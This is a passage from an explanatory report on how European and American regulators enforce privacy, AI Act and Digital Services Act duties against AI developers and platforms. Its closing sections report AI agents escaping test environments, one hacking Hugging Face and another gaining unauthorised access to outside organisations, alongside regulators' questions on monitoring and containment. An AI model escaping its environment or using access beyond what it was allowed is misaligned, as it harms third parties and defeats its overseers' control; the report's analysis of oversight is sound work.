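The DPC was more forceful with X. In August 2024 it urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop the platform from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. X agreed to stop the processing permanently, and the case ended in September. This was the first time a lead authority had used its urgent court powers over AI.

Stopping a company early matters more for AI training than for advertising. A platform can stop using someone's browsing history to choose adverts, but removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder. OpenAI told the Garante that it handled erasure requests by filtering the data out of ChatGPT's answers and excluding it from future training. Neither measure removes whatever the existing model has learned from that data.

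Agreements also leave legal questions open. In 2025 the DPC began an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). X's undertaking had stopped the processing without establishing whether it was lawful.

### Keeping DeepSeek out of Italy

Italy treated DeepSeek more harshly. The chatbot gained millions of downloads within days in early 2025, and the Garante restricted the two Chinese companies behind it from processing Italian users' data. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), the authority's summary of its year, lists the restriction first among its main actions. It also describes a similar order against a company in the British Virgin Islands that ran Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people.

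The order against DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from Italy because it failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements. OpenAI had answered a similar order by changing its product, so an emergency ban evidently leaves the company to choose between complying and leaving the market. DeepSeek's exclusion may protect people in Italy from further misuse of their data, but it does not give them the better privacy notice and easier way to object that came with OpenAI's return.

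### Smaller developers and unfinished inquiries

The Garante has also fined two smaller chatbot developers. One of them is Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika. In February 2023 the Garante blocked Replika from processing Italian users' data, and it later fined Luka €5 million. Commentators who call the OpenAI penalty the only GDPR fine for launching generative AI are therefore defining a launch narrowly.

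In July 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Character Technologies €158,000. The company runs Character.AI, where people, including children, talk to AI characters. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante found unclear information for users, weak age checks and too little protection for children. The company had also been late to write its risk assessment and appoint a representative in the EU.

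Character Technologies made some improvements during the inquiry, and the Garante ordered more. The company must improve its age checks, stop blocked children from immediately registering again and make children's accounts private by default. It has 120 days to report what it has done. As with ChatGPT in 2023, the Garante gave specific instructions that it can check, and these may matter more than a fine of this size.

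Most of the largest AI developers with European headquarters answer to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), where progress has been slow. In September 2024 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google had met its obligations before using Europeans' data to develop the language model PaLM 2 (Fortune, 2024). The inquiry into Grok's training followed in 2025. In February 2026 the DPC opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently created with Grok and published on X (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

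None of the three inquiries appears to have produced a decision yet. The DPC's large inquiries have often taken two to seven years, and AI developers replace their models much faster than that. Any ruling on PaLM 2 will therefore concern a model that Google replaced long ago. The ruling could still be useful if the DPC explains what a developer must assess before training begins, since that duty applies to every new model.

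### Quick orders and slow fines

OpenAI changed ChatGPT within about four weeks of the Italian ban, and X gave up the disputed training within about a month of the DPC's application. The fine against OpenAI came more than nineteen months after the ban, and the court annulled it about sixteen months later. Judging by these cases, an authority that wants to change an AI product is more likely to succeed by threatening the developer's access to data or users than by starting with a fine.

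The evidence for this is thin. Only a handful of cases exist, and the best known are those in which a company visibly gave way, although DeepSeek did not. The effect of the orders also cannot be fully separated from the threat of fines, because a company that ignores an order risks a fine, as OpenAI and X both knew. The Rome judgment was about which authority could act, so it is not evidence that a properly brought fine against a developer would fail, and it does not prevent a faster authority from succeeding.

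The judge also noted that an authority may adopt provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people, even if another country's authority is leading the case. Norway used this power against Meta's advertising in 2023. The Garante could therefore probably still order a temporary halt to an AI product whose developer is based in Ireland, although it could not normally follow the order with a fine of its own.

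By acting quickly, authorities gave up the chance to set a precedent. Meta learned in detail what the DPC wanted from it, but a smaller developer planning to train on public posts has no reasoned decision explaining which safeguards were essential and which were welcome but optional. It can consult the EDPB's opinion, which leaves the answer to be decided case by case, and try to infer the rest from what Meta did.

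Negotiation also bypasses the procedure that lets authorities correct one another. In the WhatsApp case, eight authorities could object because the DPC had to send them a draft decision. An agreement between the DPC and a developer need not produce a draft, so other authorities have no formal opportunity to object that the conditions are too weak. If the developer accepts the authority's interpretation, no court reviews it either. For example, no judge has had to decide whether the DPC was right about what Meta had to do, though it may well have been.

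## What open-ended duties do frontier developers owe?

The GDPR binds AI developers only when they handle personal data. If a model helped somebody make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, its developer might not have breached any GDPR principle. The EU AI Act covers such dangers in Chapter V, which sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce these duties, and it acts through its AI Office.

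### Which models count

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act gives every provider some fairly specific duties: to keep technical documents about the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and *Article 51* provides two ways to identify those models.

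A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion fragments would take 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

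A developer can therefore find out whether it has an open-ended duty by checking a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument.

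Developers keep learning to get more capability from less computing power, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but the text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

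The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities may exclude many harms. A model that gives biased advice about job applicants can do harm, but much weaker models can give the same advice, so a developer could argue that the risk is not systemic. Expert-level help with designing a pathogen fits the definition more easily. The terms "significant", "reasonably foreseeable" and "at scale" also require judgement, so two experts who agreed about what a model could do might still disagree about whether it posed a systemic risk.

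### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out four duties for providers of these models. Each combines open-ended words with a more specific requirement.

| Duty | Open-ended words | More specific part |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" | Conduct adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and document it |
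| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | "Assess", "mitigate" and "possible" | Cover the sources of risk in the model's development, release and use |
| Track and report serious incidents | "Relevant information" and "without undue delay" | Report to the AI Office |
| Protect the model from attack | An "adequate level" of cybersecurity | Protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model |

A developer that did no adversarial testing would plainly breach a duty to run tests that reflect the state of the art. If the developer did run tests, an expert has to decide whether they met that standard, and the answer can change when a competitor invents a better test. This keeps the duty up to date without new legislation, but last year's good practice may no longer be enough.

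Even the AI Act's reporting duty is vaguer than the GDPR's 72-hour rule for data breaches. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" and leaves the number of days to a voluntary code.

### Research, testing and models kept in-house

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes models built and used solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. *Recital 25* explains that the legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

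It is less clear how these exemptions apply to a model that a developer uses only internally. This matters because companies often use their most capable models before the public can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the question open but argues that the Act covers most internal use.

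One objection to this argument is that the Act applies to general-purpose models only once a provider has placed them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo replies that a model is of little use until a company builds it into a system with tools and access to data. If the company then uses that system itself, it has put the system into service, and under Recital 97 a provider's own model counts as placed on the market at that point.

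Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from product development. On this reading, training a model with a deliberately planted flaw to study it would be scientific research, but using a model to improve the training of a commercial product would not.

This reading is plausible but has weak points. Its main step relies on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override one. Also, "putting into service" means supplying a system for use in the EU, but the largest developers do much of their research in the United States. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if European staff used the system or its output, but a model used only by engineers in California might fall outside the Act.

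The Commission's guidelines partly support Pistillo's view. They treat a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer and the AI Office could easily disagree about whether automated research is "essential" to the next product. The guidelines are not binding, so a court may have to decide.

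Once a model is clearly covered, its provider must also address risks before release. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's "development", and Pistillo notes that providers must take appropriate measures throughout the model's life.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the duty

The AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Academics and other independent experts drafted one with the AI Office's help. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists three drafts, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and a final version from 10 July 2025. The final version came about ten weeks after the Act's deadline for the Code and three weeks before the duties took effect.

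The GPAI Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk.

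Each signatory writes its own Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will identify, measure and reduce these risks. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* explains that the signatory must confirm the framework before launch and notify the AI Office of it. The *Safety and Security Framework* template (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates the contents, with headings for identifying and analysing risks, deciding whether to accept them, estimating when a model will reach a higher level of risk, and checking that safeguards work.

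The Code allows signatories to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but it sets no common limit on risk. Each developer defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explains which tier it will accept and with what safety margin. One developer might not proceed with a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while another might release the same model if its filters blocked nearly all such requests.

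The Code does limit this freedom. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", and signatories must usually adopt at least the best available methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. In most cases they must also have outside experts evaluate the model. A developer with an unusually lax framework would have to defend it to the AI Office, which could compare it with competitors' frameworks.

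When signatories release a model, they give the AI Office a Model Report containing their risk assessment, their reasons for releasing the model and a description of their safeguards. Pistillo points out that the report must also describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or oversee other models, and outline how the developer plans to develop it over the next six months. The AI Office could therefore learn something about internal use even if the law on it stays unsettled.

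The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for an initial incident report. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the signatory learns that the model was involved.

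### What signing proves

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the code's signatories by January 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

Signing the Code changes how a provider shows compliance but not what it owes. Under Article 55, a provider that follows a formal European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers. The Code creates no such presumption, and ISMS.online's *What's in the New EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta therefore has the same duties as Google but cannot use the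 Code to show that it meets them.

The AI Office was more lenient with signatories until August 2026, treating those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. All providers, whether or not they signed, have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular updates, with emergency changes only in rare cases. The Code does not seem to have been revised yet. Instead, the signatories and the AI Office meet in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that on 17 July 2026 they discussed how to implement specific measures.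 These meetings resemble Black's regulatory conversations, although companies outside the Code miss much of the discussion.

### What the Commission can demand

The recent amendments to the AI Act delayed other duties but not the Commission's formal powers, which began on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers if those are not enough.

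Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can send a request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel.

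Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask for a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. It may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch how the Commission tests the model. Few data protection authorities have had comparable access to the products they investigate.

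Article 93 of the EU AI Act is unevenly worded. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the documentation duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative, but does not mention Article 55 there. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". For a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

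The Commission has to test a model before it can request a better safeguard, even if it considers the developer's framework inadequate. Otherwise, it has to persuade the developer to offer commitments, which it can then make binding. The testing requirement protects developers from requests based on guesswork, but it could delay the Commission's response when a new model spreads quickly.

The implementing regulation provides a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, similar to the Garante's emergency order against ChatGPT. However, Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission created a power the Act does not contain.

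### Fines, proof and the court

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with €800 million for breaching a GDPR principle. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93. These breaches are much easier to prove than inadequate risk mitigation.

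The AI Act explicitly allows the Commission to fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, so the Commission has little excuse for repeating the Luxembourg authority's mistake in the Amazon case. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code.

The AI Act divides the work of proof between the provider and the Commission. A provider has to demonstrate how it complies, through the Code, a European standard or its own adequate methods. The Act has no general accountability principle like the GDPR's, but this requirement has some of the same effect. To impose a fine, the Commission must find both a breach and fault. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. No court has yet decided what happens when a provider produces a careful risk assessment and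 the Commission's experts disagree with it.

A provider can challenge the fine in the EU courts, where the General Court would normally hear the case before any appeal to the Court of Justice. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount themselves. They would not have to send a flawed fine back to the regulator, which is what the Luxembourg court did with Amazon's. This power covers only fines, so if a developer challenges an order to withdraw a model, the judges can annul the order but cannot replace it with their own.

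The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

### American duties to publish and follow a framework

American states have relied more on transparency. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report when they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

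SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act on internal use. Pistillo quotes the law's requirement that a framework cover catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of a developer's own models, so this duty doesn't depend on what it means to place a model on the market.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended law drops that ban, keeps a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

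California's legislature had also passed a bill with an open-ended duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

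| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, for training that cost over $100 million |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
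| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | For the gravest violations, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |

Both the EU Code and SB 53 make the developer write its own framework. Under SB 53, a developer that promises little and keeps its promise has largely complied, although it must address every topic on the law's list and may not make misleading statements about the risks from its models. In the EU, the Commission can find that the same framework fails to mitigate systemic risk. SB 53 is therefore easier to enforce, since a court can compare what a developer did with what it published, but it does less to raise the standard.

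SB 1047 would have gone further than either by letting a California court decide, possibly after a disaster, whether a developer had been careful enough. Despite the veto, a court might still decide this in a negligence case, though it is unsettled how far American negligence law covers harm that someone else does with a model.

Federal law could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add one to a defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 binds developers unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. If Congress overrode it without creating a federal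 duty, the AI Act would become the main law requiring American developers to manage these risks.

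## Has a duty to prevent systemic risk been enforced?

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not fined any developer under the AI Act for failing to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It had gained the power to do so four months earlier. It had sent formal questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and was reportedly preparing its first investigations. The Commission has had longer to enforce a similar duty against social media platforms and online marketplaces. In May 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million for assessing its risks badly.

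### The older duty on large platforms

The duty that Temu breached comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The duty applies to platforms and search engines that about a tenth or more of the EU's population use each month and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Article 34 requires these companies to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services, and Article 35 requires them to mitigate those risks. The risks range from the spread of illegal content to harm to elections, human rights, public health and children (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

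Unlike the AI Act, the DSA does not limit systemic risks to those that only the most advanced technology can create. Its maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's. The two laws' procedures are much the same. The Commission asks for information, opens formal proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and then decides. A company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments, which Peers describes as in effect a settlement.

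The DSA also has more specific rules. For instance, a very large platform must keep a public archive of the adverts it has shown and give researchers access to data. The table separates the main cases under Articles 34 and 35 from those under other rules.

| Company | Outcome | What the case concerned | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Launching a rewards programme without first assessing its risks | Articles 34 and 35 |
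| AliExpress | Preliminary finding, June 2025 | Illegal products | Articles 34 and 35 |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | Addictive design | Articles 34 and 35 |
| Temu | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Assessing the risk of illegal products | Article 34 |
| Meta | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Scam adverts | Articles 34 and 35 |
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Misleading "verified" badges, the advert archive and researchers' access to data | Mainly specific rules |
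| TikTok | Binding commitments, December 2025 | The advert archive | Specific rule |
| Meta | Binding commitments | Tools for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions | Specific rules |

Some cases are hard to classify. In a November social media post, the European Commission announced another preliminary finding against TikTok without naming the duty involved (European Commission, 2026). Meta's commitments are easier to classify because *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (European Commission) refers to reporting and complaints systems that the DSA expressly requires.

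The DSA's duties began to apply to the first very large platforms in late August 2023. The Commission imposed its first fine, on X, 27 months later, and fined Temu for a poor risk assessment after 33 months. Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* confirms that the Temu fine was only the second under the law. The case against X had also covered the risks from illegal content and manipulated information, but the Commission left that part open when it issued the fine. It evidently found the more specific breaches easier to finish.

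However, the Temu case, which rested on the open-ended duty, took less time than the X case. The Commission fined Temu about nineteen months after opening proceedings, and X after nearly two years. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the GDPR record, in which some of the slowest cases rested on specific articles.

### How the Commission faulted a risk assessment

Temu had produced the assessment that the law required, so the Commission had to show that its contents were inadequate. Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under DSA* explains that Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own marketplace. The assessment also greatly underestimated how likely customers were to come across illegal products.

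The Commission could check that estimate from outside the company, using the results of a mystery shopping exercise in which testers bought goods from Temu as ordinary customers would. It found that shoppers were very likely to encounter unsafe baby toys and small electronics. Temu could have foreseen the first criticism without guidance, since a duty to assess the risks of its own service plainly calls for evidence about that service. The second criticism is more useful to a regulator because it rests on comparing a company's prediction with a measurement.

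Temu called the fine disproportionate. It objected that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. Any firm that improves during a long investigation can make the same complaint. The complaint has some force as an argument about what Temu should do next, but it is a poor answer to a penalty for what Temu did in 2024.

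The fine left open what an adequate assessment would contain. The Commission gave Temu until 28 August to submit an action plan (European Commission, 2026). A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission another month to decide whether the plan was good enough. Officials told reporters that the new assessment should be "state-of-the-art", with scientific backing and proof that Temu's vetting of sellers and their goods works (Cyprus Mail, *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products*, 2026). On that timetable, about two years would pass between Temu writing the rejected assessment and learning what the Commission wanted.

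The fine was for assessing risk badly, which is easier to prove than mitigating it badly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* shows that it has pursued poor mitigation too, describing a preliminary finding that Temu's measures against illegal products were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. To confirm such a finding, the Commission has to decide how much a company should have done.

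Its case against Meta suggests how it may try to do so. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed nor adequately mitigated the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Many of these adverts used AI-generated or altered images of public figures to promote fake investments. The finding relies partly on Meta's own reports (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments for the two platforms. The Commission takes this as a sign that Meta failed to learn from experience.

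This lets a regulator judge mitigation without fixing an acceptable level of risk in advance, because it can ask whether a company that keeps reporting the same danger has changed anything in response. The Commission also named gaps, such as weak detection of fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk, and suggested remedies, including verifying advertisers' identities. Meta can still reply to the findings, and the Commission may drop them. But if the Commission confirms them, other platforms will have a fairly specific list of gaps and remedies to work from, two and a half years after the case opened.

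Children's safety and addictive design have been the other main subjects. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) treats them as the area where the Commission has tested companies' risk assessments. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling and autoplay could harm its users, including children.

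The quickest result under Articles 34 and 35 involved no fine. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August the Commission made its promise not to bring them back binding. The threat of suspension changed the product much as Italy's emergency order had changed ChatGPT. Because the case ended in a settlement, nobody ruled on what a proper assessment of the rewards should have included.

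Companies have also challenged in court whether the DSA's extra duties apply to them. Peers records that Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both lost challenges to their designation in the EU's General Court and have appealed. The adult site Stripchat lost its challenge in October 2026. These cases are about which companies must assess systemic risks and don't address how well they must do it.

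OpenAI now has duties under both laws. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the DSA's extra duties take effect four months after OpenAI receives notice of the designation. They will cover risks from the ChatGPT service, but they are poorly suited to a model that OpenAI is still testing privately.

### The first requests under the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced several ways for outsiders to submit evidence, including a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records that the detailed rules for testing models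 and opening formal proceedings entered into force on 10 August.

The Commission's own account points to August as the date of the first requests for information, although some press reports in the autumn dated them to October. In an interview published on 26 August as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives the exact date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

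Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests and that others had not because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. In the requests, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, and how they secure the buildings and machines that hold them. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

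These questions cover the vaguest parts of Article 55, such as the "adequate level" of cybersecurity. A developer that receives them learns which practices the AI Office considers relevant, but not how good those practices have to be. Mätzler writes that the AI Office was very cooperative before August and now expects providers to have their documents ready.

The Commission approached more companies when enforcing a more specific duty. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, but the Commission has to ask a developer whether it could stop a model from escaping.

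### The incidents and the questions that followed

That had become urgent over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

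On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about such losses of control. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists two other subjects for the meeting, self-improving AI and how far people can still monitor what models do. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

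Virkkunen mentioned the requests again in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. She listed the same subjects as in August and again named no company, so she was probably describing the August requests, not new ones. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

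By late November the Commission had confirmed that it had asked both companies for additional information, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

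The statements are consistent if the Commission sent general questions to several leading developers in August and more pointed ones to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. It has not published a list of recipients, so it is unclear whether the two companies were also questioned in August.

The later questions come closer to testing whether a developer mitigates risk. Like the Commission's reasoning about Meta's scam adverts, they concern what a company changed after it learned of the danger. A developer that changed nothing after a serious incident would find it hard to argue that it was mitigating the risk, whatever commitments its safety framework contained.

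Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that proceedings could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

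If the Commission opened a case in December 2026 and took as long as it did with Temu, it would decide in about July 2028. Both developers would have replaced the models involved well before then. The Commission could act sooner by accepting binding commitments, as it did over TikTok's rewards, or by ordering interim measures.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The law's exemption for research, testing and development may prevent the Commission from punishing either company. The exemption applies before a model goes on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests.

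Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, disagreed with the Commission. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. To put a system into service, a company has to supply it for use. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is running against its developer's wishes, and it would be strange to say the developer had supplied it to anyone.

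This argument is stronger because the Court of Justice requires penalties to be foreseeable. A lawyer who read the exemption in early 2026 could reasonably have told a developer that the Act did not cover its private tests. Even if a court later preferred the Commission's reading, the developer could argue that it had not been negligent, because it had good reason to think the duty did not apply.

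An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the law becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison with a virus escaping a laboratory explains why Europe would want to regulate such an escape better than it explains why the Act already does. The exemption is for research that stays inside the laboratory, and an attack on a real company plainly takes place outside it. But under the Act's wording, the exemption depends on whether a model is on the market or in service, with no exception for tests that go wrong. A model can therefore do harm outside the laboratory, as an escaped virus can, without having been put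 on the market.

The Commission could rely on a different passage. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers is operating in the real world. But that passage is meant for planned, temporary tests with human participants and the authorities' prior approval, and neither developer planned to test its agents on third parties.

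Pistillo argued in 2025 that the Act covers models used only inside a company. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarises that argument as applying the law once a developer releases a system "either internally or externally". Even on this fairly broad reading, a model that staff were still testing before any internal release could remain exempt.

A better argument depends on which models were involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took part in the breach and describes one of them, Sol, as the company's flagship. Euronews reports that the tests took place before the models went on the EU market. But if OpenAI was already selling one of them in the EU, the exemption for testing before release would not clearly cover it. Recital 25, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, supports this because it keeps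 under the Act any system that researchers use but that its developer did not build solely for science.

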